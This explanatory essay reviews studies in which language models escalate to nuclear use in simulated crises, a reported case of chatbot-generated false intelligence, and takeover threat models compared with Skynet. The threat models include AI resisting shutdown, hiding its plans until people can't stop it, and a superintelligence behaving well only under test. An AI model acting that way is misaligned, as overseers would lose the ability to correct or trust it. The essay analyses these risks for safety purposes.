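Territory determines who wins Payne's games. On each turn, the side that escalates further tends to gain territory, and a side that gains enough wins outright. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. A model can even win by attacking the enemy's cities, unless the enemy does the same on that turn.

Unlike the bargaining model, Payne's game has no settlements that both sides would prefer to war. One side's gain is the other's loss, and peace earns no points, so conceding generally moves a model closer to defeat. This probably partly explains why the models refused to concede. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric" when justifying its tactical strikes.

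The rules don't fully explain the models' choices, because GPT-5.2 usually held back when it had no deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. Payne suggests that training might have made it harder for the models to concede than to escalate, or that they predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

The wording of the scenarios strongly discourages backing down. Gemini chose all-out war in the scenario where, according to the briefing, the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and success requires "decisive nuclear action". Gemini did roughly what the briefing recommended. In another game of that scenario, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence had significant gaps, and it eventually won.

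The script also gave the models personalities to play. It describes the leader of the state with the larger army as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", with a high tolerance for risk. Payne compares Gemini to President Nixon, who wanted enemies to think him capable of anything, and quotes Gemini describing its "intuitive and dramatic style" as a tool. Much of that style came from the script. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own habits in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the scripts could still have made all of them more aggressive.

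GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Its average level of escalation more than doubled under a deadline, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may become dangerous with it.

The deadline games also had different stories. One was a winner-take-all contest for minerals, and in another the loser's government is destroyed. Payne recognises that the deadline therefore wasn't the only thing that changed. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when he didn't enforce the deadline. That makes it more likely that the deadline mattered, but playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

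### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked the models separate questions instead of having them play games. For their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advises and adding sentences to the descriptions. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models from American and Chinese developers, collecting about 380,000 answers.

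In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model chooses between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

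The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek gave five identical answers only a quarter of the time. Gemini did so 72% of the time, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

Models chose a nuclear option much more often for some countries than for others, on average in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of the difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers therefore don't call the differences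 a bias, although an adviser that assumes North Korea will threaten nuclear war could be wrong in a particular crisis.

Extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

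The list of options also affects how aggressive a model appears. When the arms control questions offered only cooperation or refusal, GLM and Gemini refused in about 70% of their answers. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" added. The eight models chose it in 14 of their 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. On the escalation questions, they chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine several of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

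### Asking in Japanese

Even the language of a prompt can change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in a board game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country in the last round, after nine rounds of rising tension that Touchent wrote in advance. The prompt states that the country's leaders expect it to win, that a nuclear launch wins immediately, and that the enemy can't retaliate, but it never mentions civilians or morality.

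Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93% of runs in English when the two countries were level, but in only 17% in Japanese. When its side was already certain to win without a launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate in that second situation fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

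Touchent also told Claude Sonnet to reason in a particular language in a scenario where its side was certain to win. With the prompt in English, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect. However, the apparently neutral instruction to think the problem through in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, about as large a change as switching the reasoning to Japanese.

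The models' explanations also differed by language. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet often brought up moral costs and millions of deaths, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. When it did so in English, it launched in one of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it didn't. The moral language may have caused the restraint, or both may have come from something else. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is closely tied to the suffering of survivors, and that models learn this association from their training texts. That is plausible but unproven, and it wouldn't explain why switching to French also stopped Claude Sonnet from launching in the second situation but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53% to 100%.

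### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies from 2026, so its results are a good guide to how much the test itself matters.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a country with 12 to 20 turns to win | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country in a single decision | Under 2% of answers |
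| Touchent, in English | Advises a country in a board game whose enemy can't retaliate | 90 of 90 runs |

Differences in what the rows count can't explain a range from under 2% to 100%, even though Payne counts whole games and includes accidents. In Touchent's game, launching wins immediately and carries no penalty. Jensen and colleagues declare no winner, and the model loses nothing by recommending no escalation. Someone who saw only one of these tests could conclude that GPT-5.2 almost never recommends nuclear use or that it always does, depending on the test.

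The models' training may explain why they are so ready to use nuclear threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings that are missing from the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but accept that nobody can be sure how much each source influences a model.

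Training texts are less useful for explaining why models differ, since developers use much of the same writing. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a later stage of training, in which human raters reward answers they like, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's methods.

### What this means for AI advice

Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already help human strategists with their decisions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, Axios, 2026). States that promise human control over nuclear weapons can still use AI to prepare the options their leaders see.

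For that purpose, the inconsistency of the answers may be a more serious problem than their average level of aggression. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs. An official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once. He could then show the president only that answer, and the president might take it for the model's independent judgement.

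Two allies could also get opposite advice from the same model because their analysts work in different languages. Each answer would come with a fluent explanation, so neither ally would have an obvious reason to doubt the advice it got. A government could reduce these problems by asking the same question many times, in several wordings, and reporting all the answers. This would reveal disagreement but not which answer was right. Jensen and colleagues deliberately provide no answer key, since even experts can disagree sharply about such decisions.

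Safety tests need to resemble the crises in which officials plan to use a model, including any deadline. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games might have mistaken it for a cautious adviser and approved it. The models in these studies already have successors, whose answers could be better or worse.

### Choosing war in a game and wanting one

Playing a ruthless general in a board game doesn't show that a person wants to kill anyone. Similarly, the models in Payne's tournament had a role, a goal and a list of moves, and launching nuclear weapons was sometimes a good way to achieve the goal. Touchent used a board game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about nuclear use, particularly Claude Sonnet, which often launched nuclear weapons in the game.

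A model that wanted war should also pursue it fairly steadily. In these studies, the models' choices changed with the language, the deadline and the country, and sometimes between runs of the same prompt. That looks more like a system continuing whatever story it is given than one with its own plan for the world. Better evidence of a desire for war would be a model that kept pushing towards conflict without being asked, even when this made it worse at its task, but none of these studies tested for that.

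Restraint in such tests would be equally weak evidence of good intentions. A misaligned superintelligence that recognised a test could choose the peaceful option every time and hide its real plan. The models in these studies are far less capable, and the danger they pose doesn't depend on hidden plans. If a government gave one of them a briefing like Payne's in a real crisis and followed its advice, the result could be a nuclear war, even if the model had no goal of starting one.

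## Could AI cause a nuclear war that nobody intended, the AI included?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had got its cargo wrong. CNN published the story on 18 September as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Nobody in the story wanted a fight with China, and nothing in it suggests the chatbot had a goal of its own.

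### The Chinese ship

According to Ynetnews's account of CNN's findings, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

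Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found out how the analyst had produced it. They stopped the operation before anything happened at sea, and the ship continued its voyage.

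CNN's story depends on four unnamed people. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the detail about the boarding party to only two of them. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN, and the many later articles repeat its account without adding witnesses. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much, because Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

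CNN also quotes the claim that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That inference requires several more steps. After a boarding, China would have had to respond with force, the fighting would have had to grow into a war, and one side would have had to use nuclear weapons. If each step had a one in ten chance, a number invented for illustration, the boarding would have carried a one in a thousand chance of nuclear use. That would be a terrible risk to run over a misread cargo list, but it would not mean that a nuclear war almost happened.

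Something similar happened in 1993 without AI. American officials believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, but when inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia, they found no such chemicals. China was furious but did not respond with force. But China had agreed to the search, and there was no war nearby. An armed boarding during the Iran war would have left both governments less time to think.

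Intelligence services could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots, but AI lets them make it faster and more often. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. More than 1.3 million people used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. If one prompt in ten million led to an error as serious as the one about the ship, 30 million prompts would lead to three such errors. One of CNN's sources said that the error about the ship wasn't an isolated case.

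The checks have not grown at the same pace. Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for how staff must verify an AI's output. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

A promise to keep a human in the loop would not have prevented any of this. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* points out that people, not the chatbot, decided to intercept the ship. People also caught the error, but nobody has explained publicly whether a routine check caught it or somebody happened to be suspicious. The answer greatly affects how likely similar errors are to get through in future.

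### Automation bias

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, but CNN didn't report whether the analyst had any reason to doubt the chatbot. The officers who prepared the boarding made a different mistake. They apparently didn't know AI had produced the finding, and trusted the report because it looked like all the others. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have helped the officers, but it wouldn't have helped the analyst, who already knew.

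Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the West Point study of cadets, had earlier tested automation bias on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants did the same task the cadets did later, identifying aircraft and then keeping or changing each answer after advice from a human or an AI. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

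People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after an AI advised them. The chance rose to 25% for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge become overconfident about what AI can do, while experts know when to doubt it.

These percentages measure how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes were correct, so they aren't rates of automation bias. The researchers also couldn't assign people their level of experience with AI, so experts may differ from beginners in other ways. But if the pattern holds, an organisation that suddenly gives chatbots to three million people will have many of them near the top of the curve, at least for a while.

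People also seem to trust an unproven AI more than an unproven colleague. They followed the AI adviser more readily than the human one when both were still in testing, but followed the human slightly more readily when both had supposedly been tested extensively.

The West Point cadets did better on this point. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. They also resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Military training may therefore teach people to reject an AI's wrong advice without making them more likely to accept its correct advice.

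That 45% is probably too high because it counts everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, apparently including people who were already right and had no reason to change. The number of trials is about what one would expect if those people were included. The same problem would make both groups look better than they are at resisting wrong advice, since a participant who gave the same wrong answer as the AI would count as having rejected its advice.

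Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 2003, the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and its crews habitually relied on its automatic settings, which contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but that the crew, under great stress, overruled the system.

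Making the AI more accurate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an AI gets one answer in 10 wrong, and a wary user catches nine out of 10 errors. One answer in 100 is then wrong and goes unnoticed. A better AI gets only one answer in 100 wrong, but its user has relaxed and catches only one error in 10. Nearly one answer in 100 is still wrong and unnoticed, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot.

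Chatbots may encourage this more than older machines did because they explain themselves fluently. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Analysts have training and supervisors, which the study's participants may not have had, but several of CNN's sources saw the same habit in younger analysts.

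### Arms racing, misperception and speed

P. W. Singer thinks no leader will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He expects the danger to come from AI's effects on the humans who make that decision, and he names three of these effects in his AI Frontiers commentary.

**Arms racing.** States have often tolerated having fewer weapons than their rivals. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and still fought the British fleet to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Singer thinks leaders won't accept such a gap in AI, because they believe whoever gets ahead will win everything and those who fall behind may never catch up. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy states that AI "will decide the future", and Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that the leader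 in AI would rule the world.

Singer's evidence here is mostly about what leaders believe, but beliefs are enough to drive a race. His naval example is less reassuring than it seems, because the race helped bring about the First World War even though Germany could tolerate being behind.

**Misperception.** Countries can't measure how good a rival's AI is the way spies count ships and missiles. Arms races encourage exaggeration. In the 1950s, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. Singer also points to forged images, which American and Pakistani leaders have already shared or reacted to online, and to Chinese exercises in which each side uses AI to distort what the other's AI detects. He worries that leaders may assume AI favours whoever attacks first. European generals wrongly believed something similar about railways and fast-firing artillery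 in 1914.

The case of the Chinese ship is the best evidence for this mechanism. Nobody had tried to fool the analyst, so the case also fits Singer's view that self-deception is more dangerous than an enemy's tricks.

Hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, are launched on rockets and then manoeuvre at great speed towards their targets. Singer argues that they can steer around sensors, so the defender detects them later and has less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Leaders under that pressure tend to seize on the first idea anyone suggests. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

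This is the weakest of Singer's mechanisms as an argument about AI. Infrared satellites can still detect the launch of the rocket that carries a glide weapon, so the first warning need not come any later. The defender may lose early confirmation from radar, which is serious, but missiles from submarines close to the coast have caused a similar problem for decades. A glide weapon needs good guidance, but it would shorten the time for a decision whether or not that guidance used AI.

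### Deterrence when missiles can't hide

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, examined how AI could endanger deterrence with humans still in control. Their RAND study drew on workshops with specialists in nuclear weapons, AI and government, so its findings are informed opinion, not measurements. Their main point, which they state in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), is that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

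In one of the study's examples, an AI works out where a rival keeps its weapons. Missiles on submarines and trucks can normally survive a surprise attack because an enemy can't find them all, but the AI might find most of them.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles, and its rival has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance that none did would be less than 1%. If the rival improved to 99%, the chance that none survived would rise to 37%. At that same 99%, a country with 20 missiles would have an 82% chance of losing them all. These figures assume that each missile's fate is independent of the others. A single discovery that exposed all of them at once, such as a flaw in how they communicate, would be worse.

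Even with a 99% chance of destroying each missile, an attacker facing 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one being fired back, which should deter almost anyone. But the country that owns the missiles doesn't know how good its rival's AI is or how much risk the rival would accept. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND's announcement of the study, adds that a state might want the ability to strike first only for bargaining power, with no plan to use it, but its rival can't be sure of that.

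A frightened government could build more missiles, which costs money and adds to the arms race. It could also adopt launch on warning, or let officers in the field fire without orders. Both are quicker and cheaper than building missiles, but they make it easier for a false alarm to start a war.

The study's other example is an AI that leaders trust for advice about escalation. This was speculation in 2018, but researchers have since found that such advice can be unstable in simulated crises. According to the study's summary, reprinted by OODA Loop, these problems could arise by 2040 "even with only modest rates of technical progress". Language models have improved much faster than that since 2018, but it is secret whether submarine detection has too.

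### A war over AI

States might also fight over AI itself. If AI systems begin to do most scientific research, including research on better AI, technology could change more in a few years than it normally does in decades. This is called an AI takeoff. It would create the bargaining model's commitment problem, because a country that expected its rival to become unbeatable might prefer to fight first.

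Nuclear weapons normally stop such thinking, because the weaker side can still retaliate. A takeoff could remove that protection if the leading country invented a defence that stopped every missile, or a way to find every submarine. It would also lead to more secret breakthroughs, and so to more disagreement about who would win a war.

A war might break out even though a peaceful deal was available, because leaders didn't understand how the situation had changed since their last briefing. This kind of war should be easier to prevent than one where no deal would hold. Governments could agree early on how to share the benefits of AI and the power it brings. Sharing power is probably more important, because a country that is offered money but no say in what happens has little reason to believe the payments will continue.

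A takeoff could also make war less likely, but uncertainty about its effect can still raise the average risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, and a takeoff is equally likely to divide it by ten or multiply it by ten. The chance would then be either 0.05% or 5% a year, an average of about 2.5%, or about five times the original risk.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with spying and covert interference with a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They think the major powers are already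 in this position and that it could keep the peace, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck a bid for dominance has less reason to attempt one.

A made-up example shows when a government might find it attractive to sabotage a rival's AI program. Suppose the government values the present balance of power at 1, a rival winning the AI race at 0.2, and a major war at 0. Sabotage halves the rival's chance of winning but carries a 10% risk of war. If the government thinks the rival has a 10% chance of winning, leaving it alone is worth 0.92 and sabotage about 0.86. If it thinks the chance is 40%, leaving it alone is worth 0.68 and sabotage about 0.76. The government would choose sabotage whenever it put the chance above roughly 23%, even if that estimate was badly wrong. Politicians who announce that AI will decide everything raise their rivals' estimates of that chance.

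The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious flaw. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation would strike only after an attack that everyone can see, and if the threat works, it never has to strike. A country that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close it is. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or recommending videos. The decisive advance could also be a better algorithm, which may leave nothing to photograph.

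Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. A company can copy a trained model to another site, and an attack on one data centre would encourage a government to hide and fortify the rest. A government that expects sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary fault, such as an accidental fire in a power station.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresee some of this. They recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would respond at each step, build data centres far from cities, and accept more inspection of each other's projects. More inspection would help most, but governments would need some trust in each other to accept it, and their lack of trust causes the problem.

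Past attacks are only a partial guide to how dangerous a strike on a data centre would be. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without causing a wider war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attack on something a nuclear power values highly can therefore stay limited, but a government might value a data centre more than old bombers if it believed the data centre would decide its entire future.

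### Could AI prevent a war instead?

Geist and Lohn also give the case for AI as a stabilising force. Better collection and analysis of intelligence could help governments understand a rival's actions and misread fewer exercises and accidents as preparations for war. In the long run, they think, AI might make fewer mistakes than people do, even if it still makes some. A leader who refused to use it would then be taking the greater risk. Lohn worries about the period before that, when governments may feel pressure to use systems that aren't ready or that an enemy can corrupt.

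Better sensing can calm one side and still make the other feel exposed, as it did at the end of the missile gap. By the autumn of 1961, American spy satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missiles, far fewer than many Americans had feared, which removed one reason for panic. But the Kennedy administration then publicly announced American superiority, and some historians think this helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba.

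AI can likewise reassure one side while threatening the other. Software that tracks a rival's missile trucks could show a nervous president that they are all in their garages, which would be unlikely if the rival were about to attack. It would also show him exactly where to aim. The rival's reaction depends on which use it expects, and it will probably expect targeting.

Some uses avoid this problem because they threaten nobody. An AI could search an intelligence report for claims that its sources don't support, or list innocent explanations for an alarm while officers wait for the radar. Such software might have caught the error about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off, if it didn't repeat the first chatbot's mistake. Its users would also have to believe it. The frightened crew of the *Vincennes* fired even though a machine had given them the right answer.

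## Is Skynet a fair picture of the risk?

In July 2026, AI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Unlike Skynet, they hadn't fired a missile, and nobody had tried to switch them off first. Some people still started calling 22 July "Skynet Day". *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who heads a team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". James Cameron had already said in a 2024 video that the Skynet problem "is an actual thing".

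People who argue about whether such comparisons are fair often have different questions in mind. They may be asking whether the comparison is accurate, whether it persuades anyone, or whether it directs attention to the right safeguards. A comparison can be accurate without persuading anyone, or can persuade people but lead them to guard against the wrong thing.

### How the films compare with serious threat models

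The table compares the films with researchers' accounts of how an AI might cause a catastrophe.

| Feature | What serious threat models contain | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet fights when its operators try to switch it off | An AI may resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal while it is off | Yes |
| Skynet hates people, as many viewers remember it | Hatred plays no part | Yes, because Skynet doesn't hate people either |
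| Skynet suddenly becomes self-aware | Consciousness plays no part, but some accounts include a sudden jump in ability | No for self-awareness, disputed for suddenness |
| The military gives Skynet control of its weapons | An AI might receive control, seize it or do without it | Disputed |
| Humanoid robots hunt the survivors | Robots matter mostly as workers who could replace people | No |
| Machines fight an open war for decades | An AI hides its plans until people can't stop it | Mostly no |
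| The human resistance wins | People could stop an AI early on, but probably not once it is far stronger | Disputed for weaker AI, no for superintelligence |

The Terminator films are most accurate about why Skynet attacks, which critics often misremember. In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, dismissed stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity". The pseudonymous writer skluug replied in *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the Terminator films contain no such loathing. Skynet sees people as a threat, and in the second film they are one, because they try to shut it down. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

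Skynet kills people because they could harm it, which is a narrower motive than the one that worries some researchers. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that tries to run more computers, doesn't care about people, and changes the world until they can't live in it. People could make themselves safer from Skynet by convincing it that they would never shut it down, but that wouldn't protect them from the AI Soares describes.

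The theory that an AI would resist shutdown, as Skynet does, is about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, an AI would have to be much better at planning, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down, among other things.

**Self-awareness.** An AI wouldn't need to become conscious, as Skynet does at 2:14 a.m., to resist being switched off. The Terminator's line that Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate" is closer to what researchers argue about. skluug considers the films fairly faithful to the scenario associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single AI quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone.

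Others, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, expect people to lose control more gradually. Vox discussed his work in an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Vox interpreted his warning about AI systems that seek influence as a warning about systems that persuade people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his account was more like *Terminator*.

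Even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2021 that the Terminator cyborg was "unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades if ever", according to TRT World's *Contemplating the impact*. Weapons that find their own targets already exist, but they don't look human. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets, according to Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. Some of this software lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator.

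Soares worries about robots for a different reason. Once they can build power stations, and factories that make more robots, an AI no longer depends on human workers. On this view, a robot electrician is more dangerous than a robot soldier, because even without any fighting, people lose their ability to switch the AI off. Elon Musk hopes to build such self-replicating robots, but he has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling even the first ones to consumers.

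Sceptics and people worried about AI both reject Skynet's long war, for nearly opposite reasons. Live Science's sceptical article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI depends so much on people that in most scenarios they could stop a hostile machine by cutting its power. Soares thinks a superintelligence would be too capable to need such a war. He worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could start from almost nothing and build its own, or something more advanced.

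skluug also points out that the machines and humans in the films are fairly evenly matched, and that the machines never do anything particularly clever, presumably because there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance. *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an article in The Conversation, similarly says that the Terminator has strength and armour but lacks the extreme intelligence that people should worry about. skluug argues that more intelligent machines would make the real danger worse than the one in the films.

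People would also have to act earlier than they do in the films, where humanity loses almost everything in the first few hours and recovers over decades. Their best chance against a real AI would come before any fighting, while it still needed their power stations and they could still limit its computing power. RAND researchers concluded that a few thousand survivors could revive the species, but those survivors might not be able to defeat whatever had killed everyone else.

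P. W. Singer doubts that any leader would give an AI control of nuclear weapons, as the military does in *Terminator 2*, and several nuclear states, including the United States and China, have promised to keep humans in control. But Thorne thinks this handover may be the most accurate part of the film. The catastrophe begins when people give Skynet control because they trust it to make better decisions, and Thorne sees the same trust in the growing use of AI to pick targets and interpret intelligence.

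Both views can be right, because a government can refuse to let an AI order a launch and still rely on it for everything the president knows. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, treats the agreement between the United States and China on human control as only a starting point, because AI is beginning to enter warning and command systems in other ways. One of the officials, Pranay Vaddi, recalls that nuclear specialists in government asked why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, complains to Scripps News that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons.

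### Should people who fear AI mention Skynet?

skluug's argument for using the comparison rests on two claims: people may eventually build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both are plausible enough to make a popular film, and both are also the basis of the real concern. Someone who asks whether the danger is like *The Terminator* has therefore understood the main idea. Telling him that he hasn't may make him feel stupid, and if he then hears about a machine that might kill everyone, he may wonder what the speaker is trying to hide.

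In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Matthew Yglesias, the journalist who had put the question to Piper, agrees with skluug. He recommends answering that the danger is "basically" like *The Terminator*, then explaining that the resemblance is to Skynet, not to androids carrying shotguns. Few people will read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Yglesias says he only skimmed it.

He also considers it good evidence that worried AI researchers should embrace *The Terminator* that colleagues who think the fear is misplaced complain about it. But those colleagues might complain because the film misleads people. A BBC article that he quotes compares it with *Jaws*, which gave many viewers a false idea of sharks. The complaints suggest that the film is memorable, but it could be memorable whether it informs people or misleads them.

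Piper objected that science fiction had damaged the credibility of work on AI risk, because people who picture gun-carrying robots and a time traveller conclude that the subject is ridiculous. She preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris. That comparison is useful for thinking about regulation, because it brings to mind a company that profits from a dangerous product, but it leaves out the possibility that the product might resist being withdrawn.

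Yudkowsky fears an AI takeover more than almost anyone, but he has long warned against treating stories as evidence. Screenwriters choose events that make a good film, so Skynet starting a war shouldn't make anyone more confident that a real AI would. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, he joked that everyone in the debate was annoyed by journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

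Some people do reason this way. Golding, in *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, quotes a social media user who claimed that anything a human can imagine will happen sooner or later, and that *The Terminator* is now a documentary series. Others make the reverse mistake and dismiss a danger because they have seen it in a film. If each of the seven features in the table had an even chance of appearing in a real catastrophe, independently of the others, all seven would appear together less than 1% of the time. But a catastrophe wouldn't need all seven, so even if the film as a whole is far-fetched, that is little evidence that an AI would let people switch it off.

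The comparison probably persuades some people more than others. Some of skluug's readers objected that officials and machine learning engineers have practical jobs, are often sceptical already, and must decide quickly which ideas deserve their time. Such people may assume that a speaker who mentions *The Terminator* got his fears from it. The comparison may work better on voters, whose support matters if making AI safe requires a lot of public money. One reader who often explains AI risk said that the film made it feel more real to his listeners, and that they easily set aside the time travel.

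skluug calls it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the resemblance for fear of sounding silly. That is too harsh. Whether two things are alike depends on which features the listener has in mind, and a person who is picturing a metal skeleton gets a more accurate answer from "no".

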